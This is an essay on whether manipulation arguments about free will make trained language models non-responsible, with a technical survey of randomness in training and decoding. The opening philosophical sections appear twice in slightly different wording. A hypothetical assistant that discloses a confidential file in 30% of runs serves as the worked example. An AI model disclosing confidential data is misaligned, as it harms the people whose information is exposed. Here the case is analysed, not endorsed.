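# Random seeds, stochastic training and sampling in arguments about AI responsibility

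## The manipulation argument and how it reaches trained models

A manipulation argument about free will begins with an agent whom somebody else has engineered to act in a certain way. Many people judge that such an agent is not responsible for the act. But if determinism is true, an ordinary person's conduct also results from causes the person never controlled. Defenders of the argument find no difference between the two agents that could make only the ordinary person responsible, so they conclude that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

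Over the past decade, a few philosophers have applied this reasoning to robots and AI systems, which have real engineers rather than imagined ones. The argument seems to apply easily to a large language model, since its developer trains it towards a chosen character before it answers any users. But training and the finished model's answers also depend on random numbers, and the classic stories of engineered agents, which take place in deterministic worlds, include nothing similar.

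In this debate, to be morally responsible for an act is to deserve praise or blame for it because one did it knowingly and with the required control. This excludes blame given only for its good effects, as when an owner scolds a puppy. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Indeterminism is the thesis that they leave at least one event open. Compatibilists hold that an agent can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Among their opponents, libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) hold that responsibility requires indeterminism and that some agents are free, while sceptics hold that nobody is responsible in this sense.

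### Plum and Ernie

The philosopher Derk Pereboom, a sceptic, built the most discussed version of the manipulation argument from four stories about Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells the stories, and *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) quotes the second from Pereboom's book. In all four, Plum's world is deterministic and he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set: his decision comes from a process that responds to reasons, and it fits his higher-order attitudes (his attitudes towards his own desires).

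- **Case 1, direct neural control.** A team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he begins to think about his situation they press a button. This puts him into a strongly egoistic course of reasoning, which they know will end in the decision to kill White. Without the button he would not have been egoistic enough to do it.
- **Case 2, programming at the start.** The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically often, though not always. They intended that in his present circumstances this would causally determine him to kill. He keeps a general ability to regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him.
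- **Case 3, upbringing.** There are no neuroscientists. Plum grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies in him, with the same result.
- **Case 4, ordinary determinism.** Plum comes to have the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators in the picture, and kills White.

Pereboom starts from the judgment that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and extends it to each later case in turn. Case 2 differs from Case 1 mainly in timing, and Pereboom thinks it makes no difference whether Plum was programmed seconds or decades before the killing. If no single step from one case to the next makes Plum responsible, he is not responsible in Case 4 either, where his situation is the same as everyone's in a deterministic world.

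In Alfred Mele's zygote case, Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who knows all its laws and its complete state at a certain moment. She wants a particular event to happen thirty years later, so she assembles a zygote in Mary, atom by atom, that will grow into Ernie, a man who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to be ideally self-controlled. When the day comes, he deliberates rationally, judges the act best and performs it, and Diana has not interfered with him since before he was born. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares him with Bernie, who is like Ernie in every respect except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people want to say that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all, although the two men are internally alike.

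One might object that Diana planned only one act, so at most Ernie's responsibility for that act is in doubt. Gudmunsen reports that Mele responds by expanding her plan to cover everything Ernie ever does.

Diana's work, like the programming in Case 2, is original-design manipulation, which sets up an agent's character before the agent exists or acts. Pressing the button in Case 1 is mid-life manipulation, which changes an agent who already has a character. The difference matters because some of the best explanations of why Plum is not responsible in Case 1 do not apply to Ernie.

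### The two premises and the replies to them

Stripped of its stories, the argument as De Marco and Cyr set it out is short:

1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the act.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility separates the manipulated agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary agents in deterministic worlds are not responsible for their acts, and compatibilism is false.

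The conclusion leaves open why determined agents are not responsible, and De Marco and Cyr note that a defender needs further premises to show that determinism itself is the reason. This gap matters for any system that uses random numbers. If determinism is what removes Plum's responsibility, an undetermined Plum might be responsible, and philosophers have written indeterministic versions of the cases partly to test this. But adding indeterminism may not make Plum responsible if the problem is that the killing does not originate in him in the way responsibility requires (the condition philosophers call sourcehood).

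A compatibilist has to reject one of the premises. Michael McKenna gave the two strategies their standard names. A hard-line reply denies the first premise and accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. Harry Frankfurt took this line. He held that responsibility depends on how a person's will is organised when he acts and whether he identifies with the motives he acts on, not on how he came to be that way, so a manipulator could create a morally free agent. Gary Watson argued that a compatibilist has little choice but to take the hard line, because if determination by a designer undermines freedom, determination by nature should undermine it too.

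Hard-liners have to say that Plum deserves blame for a killing that someone else set off with a button, and they have tried to make this easier to accept. John Martin Fischer suggests that people who hesitate over such cases are noticing a lack of autonomy, which in his view responsibility does not require. Others suspect that the manipulator's villainy distracts us from judging the victim. De Marco and Cyr describe a case that tests this suspicion because it has no manipulator. Natalie, a very kind woman, sleeps through a freak electromagnetic storm that leaves her with a murderer's values, and the next day she kills her neighbour. Anyone who excuses Natalie must be reacting to something other than a manipulator.

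McKenna's own reply runs Pereboom's series backwards, starting from Case 4. He argues that an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case, and ought to be agnostic. Since Pereboom insists that no step in the series makes a difference to responsibility, the inquirer should be agnostic about Case 1 too. The reply shows that the claim of no difference works equally well in both directions, and that the argument's force depends on whether one trusts one's judgment about Case 1 or Case 4 more. It does not vindicate compatibilism, and it will not persuade someone who finds the verdict on Case 1 much firmer than any doubt about Case 4.

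Soft-line replies concede that the manipulated agent is not responsible, but deny the second premise by looking for a relevant difference between him and the rest of us. On bypassing views, the difference is that the manipulators bypassed the victim's capacities for governing his own mind. That fits Case 1 well, but it cannot explain why Ernie is not responsible, because he had no such capacities when Diana acted. Manipulator-focused views look instead at the victim's relation to another agent. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* summarises Herdova's view that Ernie is Diana's tool, whereas ordinary determined agents are nobody's tool. Her marks of a tool include that someone intentionally, covertly and without consent ensures that the agent acts in certain ways, and that this person has an interest in the agent acting in those ways.

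According to De Marco and Cyr, the main worry about soft lines is that whatever condition the soft-liner proposes, opponents seem able to invent a victim who meets it and still looks blameless. Natalie, for example, meets the tool view's condition and still looks blameless. Philosophers also commonly mix the strategies, taking a soft line on the button case and a hard line on Ernie's.

### Robots as manipulated agents

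Philosophers who apply the manipulation argument to machines keep the first premise and change the second. They find no relevant difference between the machine and the manipulated human, and conclude that the machine is not responsible either. This conclusion does not extend to ordinary people, and a compatibilist can accept every step if she has a soft-line account of how they differ from the manipulated human.

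Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, grant robots every capacity that moral agency needs and argue only from the robots' history. They were dissatisfied with a familiar pattern in machine ethics, in which a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or reflection on one's own desires, and a roboticist promises to build it into the next generation. They take their history-sensitive theory and their lead example from Mele. In the example, Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has a more varied life that she endorses after years of reflection, until their dean hires brainwashers to erase her values and give her Ann's. The two women are then psychologically alike in the relevant respects, but on Mele's account only Ann is autonomous.

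Unlike Beth, a robot had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele anticipated this kind of case. He counts a value or desire as compelled when an agent's own psychology prevents her from taking voluntary steps that would enable her to shed it, and she did not arrange this herself. If a devil creates an agent with values she cannot shed, those values are compelled from the start. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position, even when they use machine learning. A robot cannot start learning without some objective, such as the reward function that scores its behaviour in reinforcement learning. Engineers supply the objective, the robot cannot shed it, and it steers everything the robot later learns.

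This last step needs some repair before it applies to a language model. The reward function is part of the training procedure, not the finished model, so the compelled values would have to be whatever dispositions training left behind. This repair seems to work, since a model in use cannot normally rewrite its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds).

Hakli and Mäkelä object to the kind of determination that engineering involves, not to determination as such, and they allow that outside factors may well determine human characters too. Proving that chance affected a model's training would therefore not, on its own, answer them. They also say that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. This makes their argument harder to escape, but I suspect it also makes it harder to keep from applying to humans, because children are born with hungers and fears that nobody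 chose and that few adults can shed.

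## The manipulation argument and how it reaches trained models

A manipulation argument about free will begins with an agent whom someone else has engineered to act in a certain way. Many people judge that such an agent is not responsible for the act. If determinism is true, an ordinary person's actions also trace back to causes the person never controlled, and defenders of the argument find no difference between the two agents that would make only one of them responsible. They conclude that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

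Over the past decade, a handful of philosophers have applied this reasoning to robots and AI systems, which have real engineers. It seems to apply easily to a large language model, because the developer trains the model towards a chosen character before it answers any users. But both the training and the model's answers also depend on random numbers. The classic stories of engineered agents take place in deterministic worlds and include no such randomness.

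In this debate, to be morally responsible for an act is to deserve praise or blame for it because one did it knowingly and with the required control. This excludes blame given only for its good effects, as when an owner scolds a puppy. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Indeterminism is the thesis that they leave at least one event open. Compatibilists hold that an agent can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. Among their opponents, libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) hold that responsibility requires indeterminism and that some agents are free, while sceptics hold that nobody is responsible in this sense.

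### Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic, developed the most discussed version of the manipulation argument, which uses four stories about Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells the series, and *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) quotes the second story from Pereboom's book. In all four, Plum's world is deterministic and he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. His decision comes from a process that responds to reasons, and it fits his higher-order attitudes (his attitudes towards his own desires).

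- Case 1, direct neural control. A team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he begins to think about his situation they press a button. This puts him into a strongly egoistic course of reasoning, which they know will end in the decision to kill White. Without the button he would not have been egoistic enough to do it.
- Case 2, programming at the start. The neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically often, though not always. They intended that in his present circumstances this would causally determine him to kill. He keeps a general ability to regulate his conduct by moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him.
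- Case 3, upbringing. There are no neuroscientists. Plum grows up in an egoistic society that instils the same tendencies in him, with the same result.
- Case 4, ordinary determinism. Plum comes to have the same tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, with no manipulators in the picture, and kills White.

Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, then extends that judgment to each later case in turn. Case 2 differs from Case 1 mostly in timing, and Pereboom thinks it doesn't matter whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the killing. If no single step makes Plum responsible, he is not responsible in Case 4 either, and Case 4 could describe anyone in a deterministic world.

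Alfred Mele's zygote case makes the argument in one step. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who knows all its laws and its complete state at one moment. She wants a particular event to occur thirty years later, so she assembles a zygote in a woman named Mary, choosing its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to be ideally self-controlled. He deliberates rationally, judges the act best and performs it, and Diana has not intervened since she made the zygote. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares him with Bernie, who is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people want to say that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all, although the two men do not differ internally.

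One might object that Diana planned only one of Ernie's acts, so at most his responsibility for that act is in doubt. Gudmunsen reports that Mele answers by expanding her plan to cover everything Ernie ever does.

Diana's work, like the programming in Case 2, is original-design manipulation, which sets up an agent's character before the agent exists or acts. The button in Case 1 is mid-life manipulation, which changes an agent who already has a character. The distinction matters because some of the most natural explanations of why Plum is not responsible in Case 1 do not apply to Ernie.

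### The two premises and the replies to them

Without its stories the argument is short. De Marco and Cyr set it out roughly like this:

1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the act.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility separates the manipulated agent from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary agents in deterministic worlds are not responsible for their acts, and compatibilism is false.

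The conclusion leaves open why determined agents are not responsible, and De Marco and Cyr note that a defender needs further premises to show that determinism itself is the reason. This matters for any system that uses random numbers. If determinism is the reason Plum is not responsible, an undetermined Plum might be responsible, and philosophers have written indeterministic versions of the cases that bear on this. If the reason is instead that the killing does not originate in Plum in the way responsibility requires (a condition called sourcehood), then removing determinism may not make him responsible.

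A compatibilist has to reject one of the premises, and Michael McKenna gave the two strategies their usual names. A hard-line reply denies the first premise and accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. Harry Frankfurt took this line. He held that what matters is whether a person identifies with the motives he acts on, however he came to be that way, so a manipulator could create a morally free agent. Gary Watson argued that if determination by a designer undermines freedom, determination by nature should too, which leaves a compatibilist little reason to object to designers as such.

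Hard-liners have to say that Plum deserves blame for a killing that someone else set off with a button, and they have tried to make this easier to accept. John Martin Fischer suggests that our intuitions about such victims respond to their lack of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. Others suspect that the manipulator's villainy distorts our judgement of the victim. De Marco and Cyr describe a case that tests for this. A very kind woman, Natalie, sleeps through a freak electromagnetic storm that leaves her with a killer's values, and the next day she kills her neighbour. Since the case has no manipulator, anyone who excuses Natalie cannot be reacting to one.

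McKenna's own reply runs Pereboom's series backwards, starting from Case 4. He argues that an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case and ought to be agnostic. If, as Pereboom insists, no step in the series makes a difference, the inquirer should be agnostic about Case 1 too. The claim of no difference therefore works equally well in both directions, and a good part of the dispute is about whether to trust the judgment about Case 1 or the one about Case 4. The reply does not vindicate compatibilism, and it will not persuade someone who is much more confident in the verdict on Case 1 than in any doubt about Case 4.

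Soft-line replies deny the second premise. They concede that the manipulated agent is not responsible but hold that he differs from the rest of us in some relevant way. On bypassing views, the difference is that the manipulators bypassed his capacities for governing his own mind. This fits Case 1 well but cannot explain Ernie, who had no capacities to bypass when Diana acted. Manipulator-focused views appeal instead to the victim's relation to another agent. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* summarises Herdova's view that Ernie is Diana's tool, whereas ordinary determined agents are not the tools of other agents. Her marks of a tool include that someone intentionally, covertly and without consent ensures that the agent acts in certain ways, and that this person has an interest in the agent's doing so.

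The main worry about soft lines is that, whatever condition the soft-liner proposes, it seems possible for opponents to invent a victim who meets it and still looks blameless. Natalie's case already raises this problem for the tool view. Many philosophers mix the strategies, for instance by taking a soft line on the button case and a hard line on Ernie's case.

### Robots as manipulated agents

Philosophers who apply these ideas to machines keep the first premise, that the manipulated human is not responsible, but change the second. They find no relevant difference between the machine and the manipulated human, and conclude that the machine is not responsible either. The argument implies nothing about ordinary people, so a compatibilist can accept every step if she has a soft-line account of how ordinary people differ from the manipulated human.

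In machine ethics, philosophers often name a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or reflection on one's own desires, and roboticists promise to build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) therefore grant robots every capacity that moral agency needs and argue from history alone. They use Mele's history-sensitive theory and take their main example from him. Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has a more varied life that she endorses after years of reflection, until their dean hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Afterwards the two women are psychologically alike in the relevant respects, but on Mele's account Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

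Unlike Beth, a robot had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Mele had anticipated such cases. He counts a value or desire as compelled when an agent's own psychology prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could shed it, and she did not arrange this herself. If a devil creates an agent with unsheddable values, those values are compelled from the start. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in this position and that machine learning does not change it. A robot cannot start learning without some objective, such as the reward function that scores its behaviour in reinforcement learning. Engineers supply the objective, the robot cannot shed it, and it guides everything the robot learns afterwards. In the later *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä present this as a claim about what is conceptually possible, not just about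 present machines, and add that a robot cannot carry even part of the responsibility in a team of humans and machines.

The step about reward needs some revision before it applies to a language model. The reward function is part of the training procedure, not the finished model, so the compelled values would have to be whatever dispositions training left behind. The revised step seems to work, since a model in use normally cannot rewrite its own weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds).

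Hakli and Mäkelä object to the kind of determination that engineering involves, not to determination as such, and they allow that outside factors may well determine human characters too. Proving that chance affected a model's training would therefore not, on its own, answer them. They also say that the source of compulsion need not be an agent. This makes their argument harder to escape, but it may also make it apply to humans, because children are born with hungers and fears that nobody chose and that few adults can shed. Their best answer is probably their own example of a mercenary, raised by a tyrannical soldier, who comes to doubt his work and becomes a peace activist. People can apparently give up most of what their upbringing put into them. If that is the real difference between people and machines, the argument rests on a claim about how deeply a machine can revise itself, which is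 less obviously a conceptual matter.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar verdict by a different distinction. He holds that manipulation excuses someone if it shapes his beliefs and desires so that he can only want what the manipulator wants, but not if it only limits his possible actions and he freely wants the one he takes. Courtenage argues that designing a machine shapes what it can want in this way, because the design has to assure the makers that the machine will pursue their goal. He thinks manipulation excuses only when it is total, so it does not excuse companies, which are also artificial but whose human members bring in a will that the company's design did not fix.

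Courtenage also replies to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had called artificial agents free partly because they are non-deterministic. First, he argues that a random factor that picks action A over action B does not show that the machine intended A. A person who lets dice decide is responsible for the result only because she chose to use the dice, and the machine's designers made that choice for it. Second, he argues that randomness only selects among the available options, which the design still determines.

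The point about options seems right, if limited, but the point about dice may also count against human responsibility. If human choices involve indeterminism somewhere in the brain, nobody chose to have it there. An agent who had to choose her source of chance before it could count in her favour could never make the first such choice. A libertarian would reject this requirement for people, and it is not clear why it should apply only to machines.

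Courtenage concedes that a sufficiently "weak design" might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He imagines a robot whose only instruction is to make humans happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn the rest. He does not say how weak the design must be. Weakness here means how general the goal is, which is independent of randomness, since a developer can aim at a very specific character and miss it by chance, or aim at a vague one with no chance involved.

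The most direct opposition to Hakli and Mäkelä comes from Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* (2025, *Ethics and Information Technology*), which argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Gudmunsen takes the replies philosophers have already given to cases like Ernie's and works out what each implies for artificial agents. He finds that every reply allows for responsible designed agents, though some constrain the designer far more than others.

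Gudmunsen's earlier doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, defends a soft line. He agrees that Ernie and Plum in Case 2 are not responsible, and holds that design undermines autonomy when the designer's actions are the causal source of what the agent does. An agent whose actions have their source in natural or other non-agential forces would not have its autonomy undermined in this way. He suggests random design and evolutionary design as possible ways to produce such an agent, and thinks evolution is the more achievable of the two. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree with him about whether compulsion needs an agent behind it. If it does, chance that displaces the developer as the source of a model's conduct could matter a great deal, but if natural forces can compel as well as a brainwasher can, so can chance.

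A machine can also be called blameworthy in a sense that manipulation arguments don't address. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe a self-driving taxi that runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would cost money. They think it is fitting to call the taxi ruthless and disapprove of what it did, wherever its ruthlessness came from. But they say that this is not the sense in which an agent deserves harmful blame, and that manipulation arguments are about desert. Their view of the taxi therefore leaves open whether it deserves anything.

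### An assistant that discloses a file in 30% of runs

Suppose an assistant built on a language model has access to a confidential file and receives the same prompt in many separate runs. It discloses the file in 30% of the runs and declines in the other 70%. Consider one of the runs in which it discloses the file.

This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that the assistant meets every other condition of agency. It knows what the file is and that disclosing it wrongs somebody. It can weigh reasons and act on them, and if responsibility requires consciousness, it is conscious. Many people would reject all of these assumptions. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, for example, ties moral agency to intentionality, normative understanding and accountability, and denies that artificial systems have it. That may well be true of every system now in use.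 But the question about randomness arises only for an assistant that meets these conditions, because one that doesn't is not responsible whether or not its history contains any random numbers.

With these things granted, the assistant stands closest to Ernie and to the Plum of Case 2. Nobody presses a button while it reads the prompt. Its developer shaped its dispositions before it ever acted and has an interest in how it behaves, which is one of Herdova's marks of a tool. (Retraining a model that already has a settled character would look more like what the brainwashers did to Beth.)

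The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, the training run used random numbers, and with different ones the same developer, following the same plan, might have produced an assistant that disclosed more often or hardly ever. Second, even with the weights fixed and the prompt unchanged, the assistant sometimes discloses and sometimes declines. Diana knew what Ernie would do, but a developer who understood the weights perfectly could give only the probability of each response, unless she also knew which random numbers would be used.

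Randomness in the assistant's training or output may make its case different from Plum's. This matters little to a hard-liner like Frankfurt, who never thought that Plum's history excused him. For Hakli and Mäkelä, it would matter whether chance changes the kind of history the assistant has. The difference matters most to incompatibilists who excuse Plum because, given the past and the laws of nature, he could not have done otherwise. They have to establish whether the assistant's random numbers are indeterministic at all and, if they are, whether an undetermined disclosure is anything more than bad luck.

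## Where randomness enters training and text generation

The assistant's disclosure depended on random numbers drawn during its training, perhaps months before it received the prompt, and on others drawn as it answered. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses its weights to compute a score for every token that could come next. A separate routine, the decoder, uses the scores to pick one token and adds it to the sequence. These steps repeat until the answer is complete.

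### Starting weights, data order and dropout

Developers start training from random weights because, if every weight began at the same value, the units within a layer would all receive the same corrections and could never develop different functions. The developers of OLMo 2, an open family of models with up to 32 billion weights, drew each starting weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, with the far tails cut off. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that they switched to this curve from an earlier scheme to make training more stable. They chose the distribution for reasons unrelated to the finished model's character, and the starting values contain no information about language or about confidential files.

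The second random draw is the order of the training text. At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, works out how to change the weights so that the tokens that come next get higher probabilities, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, a batch held 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. The whole collection held about 3.9 trillion tokens, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) notes that the developers shuffled it at random before training. The developers chose what went into the collection, but the shuffle, which is meant to make every order equally likely, determined which texts shared a batch and which came last.

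For the last 5 to 10% of the training computation, OLMo 2's developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model three separate times, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different random order. They then averaged the three sets of weights to get a better model. Averaging presumably also makes the final weights depend less on any single shuffle, although all three runs started from the same earlier training.

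Dropout, which many introductions to neural networks cover, is a third random step. At each training step the computer sets a random selection of the network's internal signals to zero, with a probability the developer chooses. This makes the network less likely to memorise its training examples. Developers of large language models mostly leave dropout out, because they usually train on each text only once, which gives the model little opportunity to memorise. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion weights with various amounts of dropout and got better results with none. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) agrees that developers of large models have largely abandoned ordinary dropout, but argues for a variant that skips whole layers at random.

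Newer training methods add further random steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with up to 1.6 trillion weights, describes machines that exchange some of their proposed weight changes in a shorter number format. To shorten the numbers, the machines round them up or down at random. The developers chose the rounding rule, in which the odds depend on the value being rounded. A value three quarters of the way from one permitted number to the next has a three in four chance of being rounded up.

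### Answers sampled during reinforcement learning

Training on text yields a model that can continue a text plausibly. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make some kinds of answer more likely than others, and here the model's own random outputs become its training material. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each training prompt the current model samples a group of answers, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. The method then compares each reward with the average for its group:

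Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable.

Suppose the developer trains the assistant not to disclose confidential files. She samples eight answers to one prompt and scores each refusal 1 and each disclosure 0. If six answers are refusals and two are disclosures, the average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each refusal gets A = 0.58 and each disclosure gets A = −1.73, so the update strongly reduces the probability of disclosures.

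With a different set of draws, the model could have learned nothing. If all eight answers get the same reward, every A is zero, and *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) drops such groups because they provide no learning signal. A model that discloses in 30% of its answers would produce eight refusals in a row about 6% of the time. At a disclosure rate of 3%, this would happen about 78% of the time, leaving the scoring procedure with nothing to correct. Developers sample many groups over many prompts, so training eventually corrects rare behaviour, but how early and how often it does so depends partly on chance.

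Unlike the earlier distributions, the one in this step comes from the model's current weights. The developer chooses the prompts, the scoring rule, the number of answers and the sampling settings, but the weights give each answer its probability. Each update changes the weights, and therefore the probabilities for the next round of answers, whereas training does not change the bell curve used to draw the starting weights.

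*DeepSeek-V4* describes sampling in two stages. Its developers used GRPO to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. They then had a single model generate its own answers and trained it to match the probabilities assigned by more than ten of these specialists.

Interruptions could also distort the sampling, because the cluster sometimes stops a job in the middle of an answer. If the system restarted the answer from scratch, short answers would be overrepresented, since they are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. The system therefore saves each token as soon as it appears and resumes from the last saved token.

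### From scores to a token

Once training is over the weights stay fixed, and the deliberate randomness comes from the decoder. The scores that the model computes, called logits, can be any numbers. The decoder turns them into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. T is the temperature, a positive number that either the developer or whoever runs the model sets. Lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between the logits, and raising it reduces them.

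A model with a vocabulary of two tokens might assign them logits of 2.0 and 1.0. At temperature 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. At temperature 0.5, each logit doubles before the exponential, so the exponentials are 54.6 and 7.39 and the probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119.

To sample a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1 and draws a number uniformly at random from that interval. Suppose the draw is 0.80. At temperature 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.731, so the draw selects the second token. At temperature 0.5, the first token covers 0 to 0.881, so the same draw selects the first token. The selected token therefore depends on the logits computed with the model's weights, the temperature set by the operator, and the random draw.

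This bears on the assistant's figure of 30%. Imagine that its decision came down to a single token, with probability 0.3 for disclosing and 0.7 for declining at temperature 1. The same weights would disclose about 16% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 40% at temperature 2. An operator can therefore change how often the assistant discloses without changing anything it learned. (Real answers take many tokens, so the rate would not move so neatly.)

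Decoders can also restrict the options before sampling one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent with four possible next steps: looking up an order (probability 0.637), escalating the case (0.202), asking for clarification (0.142) or denying the request (0.019).

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and uses no random number. Here it looks up the order. Software that offers a temperature of 0 usually means this, since the softmax formula cannot divide by zero.
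- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, looking up the order gets 0.759 and escalating gets 0.241.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 0.9 it keeps the first three, so the agent can never deny the request at this step.

An assistant calls software tools by generating short pieces of text, so one sampled token can make the difference between a harmless action and a harmful one. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so two runs that differ in one token may go on to produce very different text. The same is true of the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that such reasoning comes from ordinary token-by-token generation, and that a standard network does not branch at random inside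 a single calculation. If the assistant weighs reasons in writing before it discloses the file, the decoder samples the words of that reasoning too.

### Pseudorandom generators and seeds

The random numbers in all these steps normally come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output passes statistical tests for randomness. To produce each number, the generator uses a fixed rule to update its internal state and compute the number from it. The seed is a number that sets the initial state and so determines everything the generator will output.

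A toy pseudorandom number generator multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. Divided by 16, these become 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5, 0.6875, 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.75. If a decoder used them to choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, the first six draws, all below 0.731, would select the first token, and the seventh would select the second. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can work out these choices in advance. The toy generator repeats itself after sixteen numbers, while the generators in real use have far longer cycles and much better statistical properties.

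One training program may use several random number generators. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) lists three defaults, which are the Mersenne Twister in Python, PCG in the numerical library NumPy, and Philox for graphics processors in the machine-learning library PyTorch. A programmer has to seed each of them and can easily miss one. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the generator for starting weights and dropout but not the one that shuffled the data, so three runs with different seeds went through the training data in the same order.

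People often choose seeds by hand. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* used 0 to evaluate its language model and 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32 to specify its training runs, and these numbers are clearly not random. Whether a draw from such a seed looks random doesn't settle whether it involves any indeterminism.

The same seed ought to reproduce the same output, and Hydari and Iqbal explain why with an argument by induction. If two copies of a model have the same weights and prompt, their random number generators are in the same state, and the calculation runs identically, both copies compute the same probabilities. The generators supply the same draw, so both decoders select the same token. Both copies then have the same longer text, and their generators have advanced by the same amount, so the next token will also match, as will every later one. Training works the same way in principle. With the same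 data, code and seeds, the starting weights, the shuffle and the sampled answers should all be the same, and so should the finished weights.

### Why the same seed can give different results

The induction assumes that the same inputs always yield exactly the same probabilities. This often fails on real hardware because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models commonly use 16-bit formats, which keep far fewer digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their true sum is zero, but the program produces 102 different totals.

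Adding numbers in a fixed order would remove the problem, but GPUs split long sums among many processing cores. In some operations, each core adds its part as soon as it finishes, so the order can vary. *DeepSeek-V4* locates this problem mainly in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each weight should change. Two training runs with identical seeds can therefore differ. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) fixes the seeds for starting weights, data order and sampling, but does not claim to reproduce a run exactly, because some GPU operations are nondeterministic.

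Thinking Machines Lab attributes variation in finished models' answers to changes in batch size. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. The software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Many people blamed the race between cores for this variation too, but the lab argues that this is mostly wrong, since the calculation that produces the logits normally contains no such race. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same answers. But a user doesn't control the other requests, so to her the answer varies for no visible reason.

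*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this account. Repeated runs on identical inputs gave results that matched to the last bit when the hardware, software, number format and division of work among GPUs were held constant.

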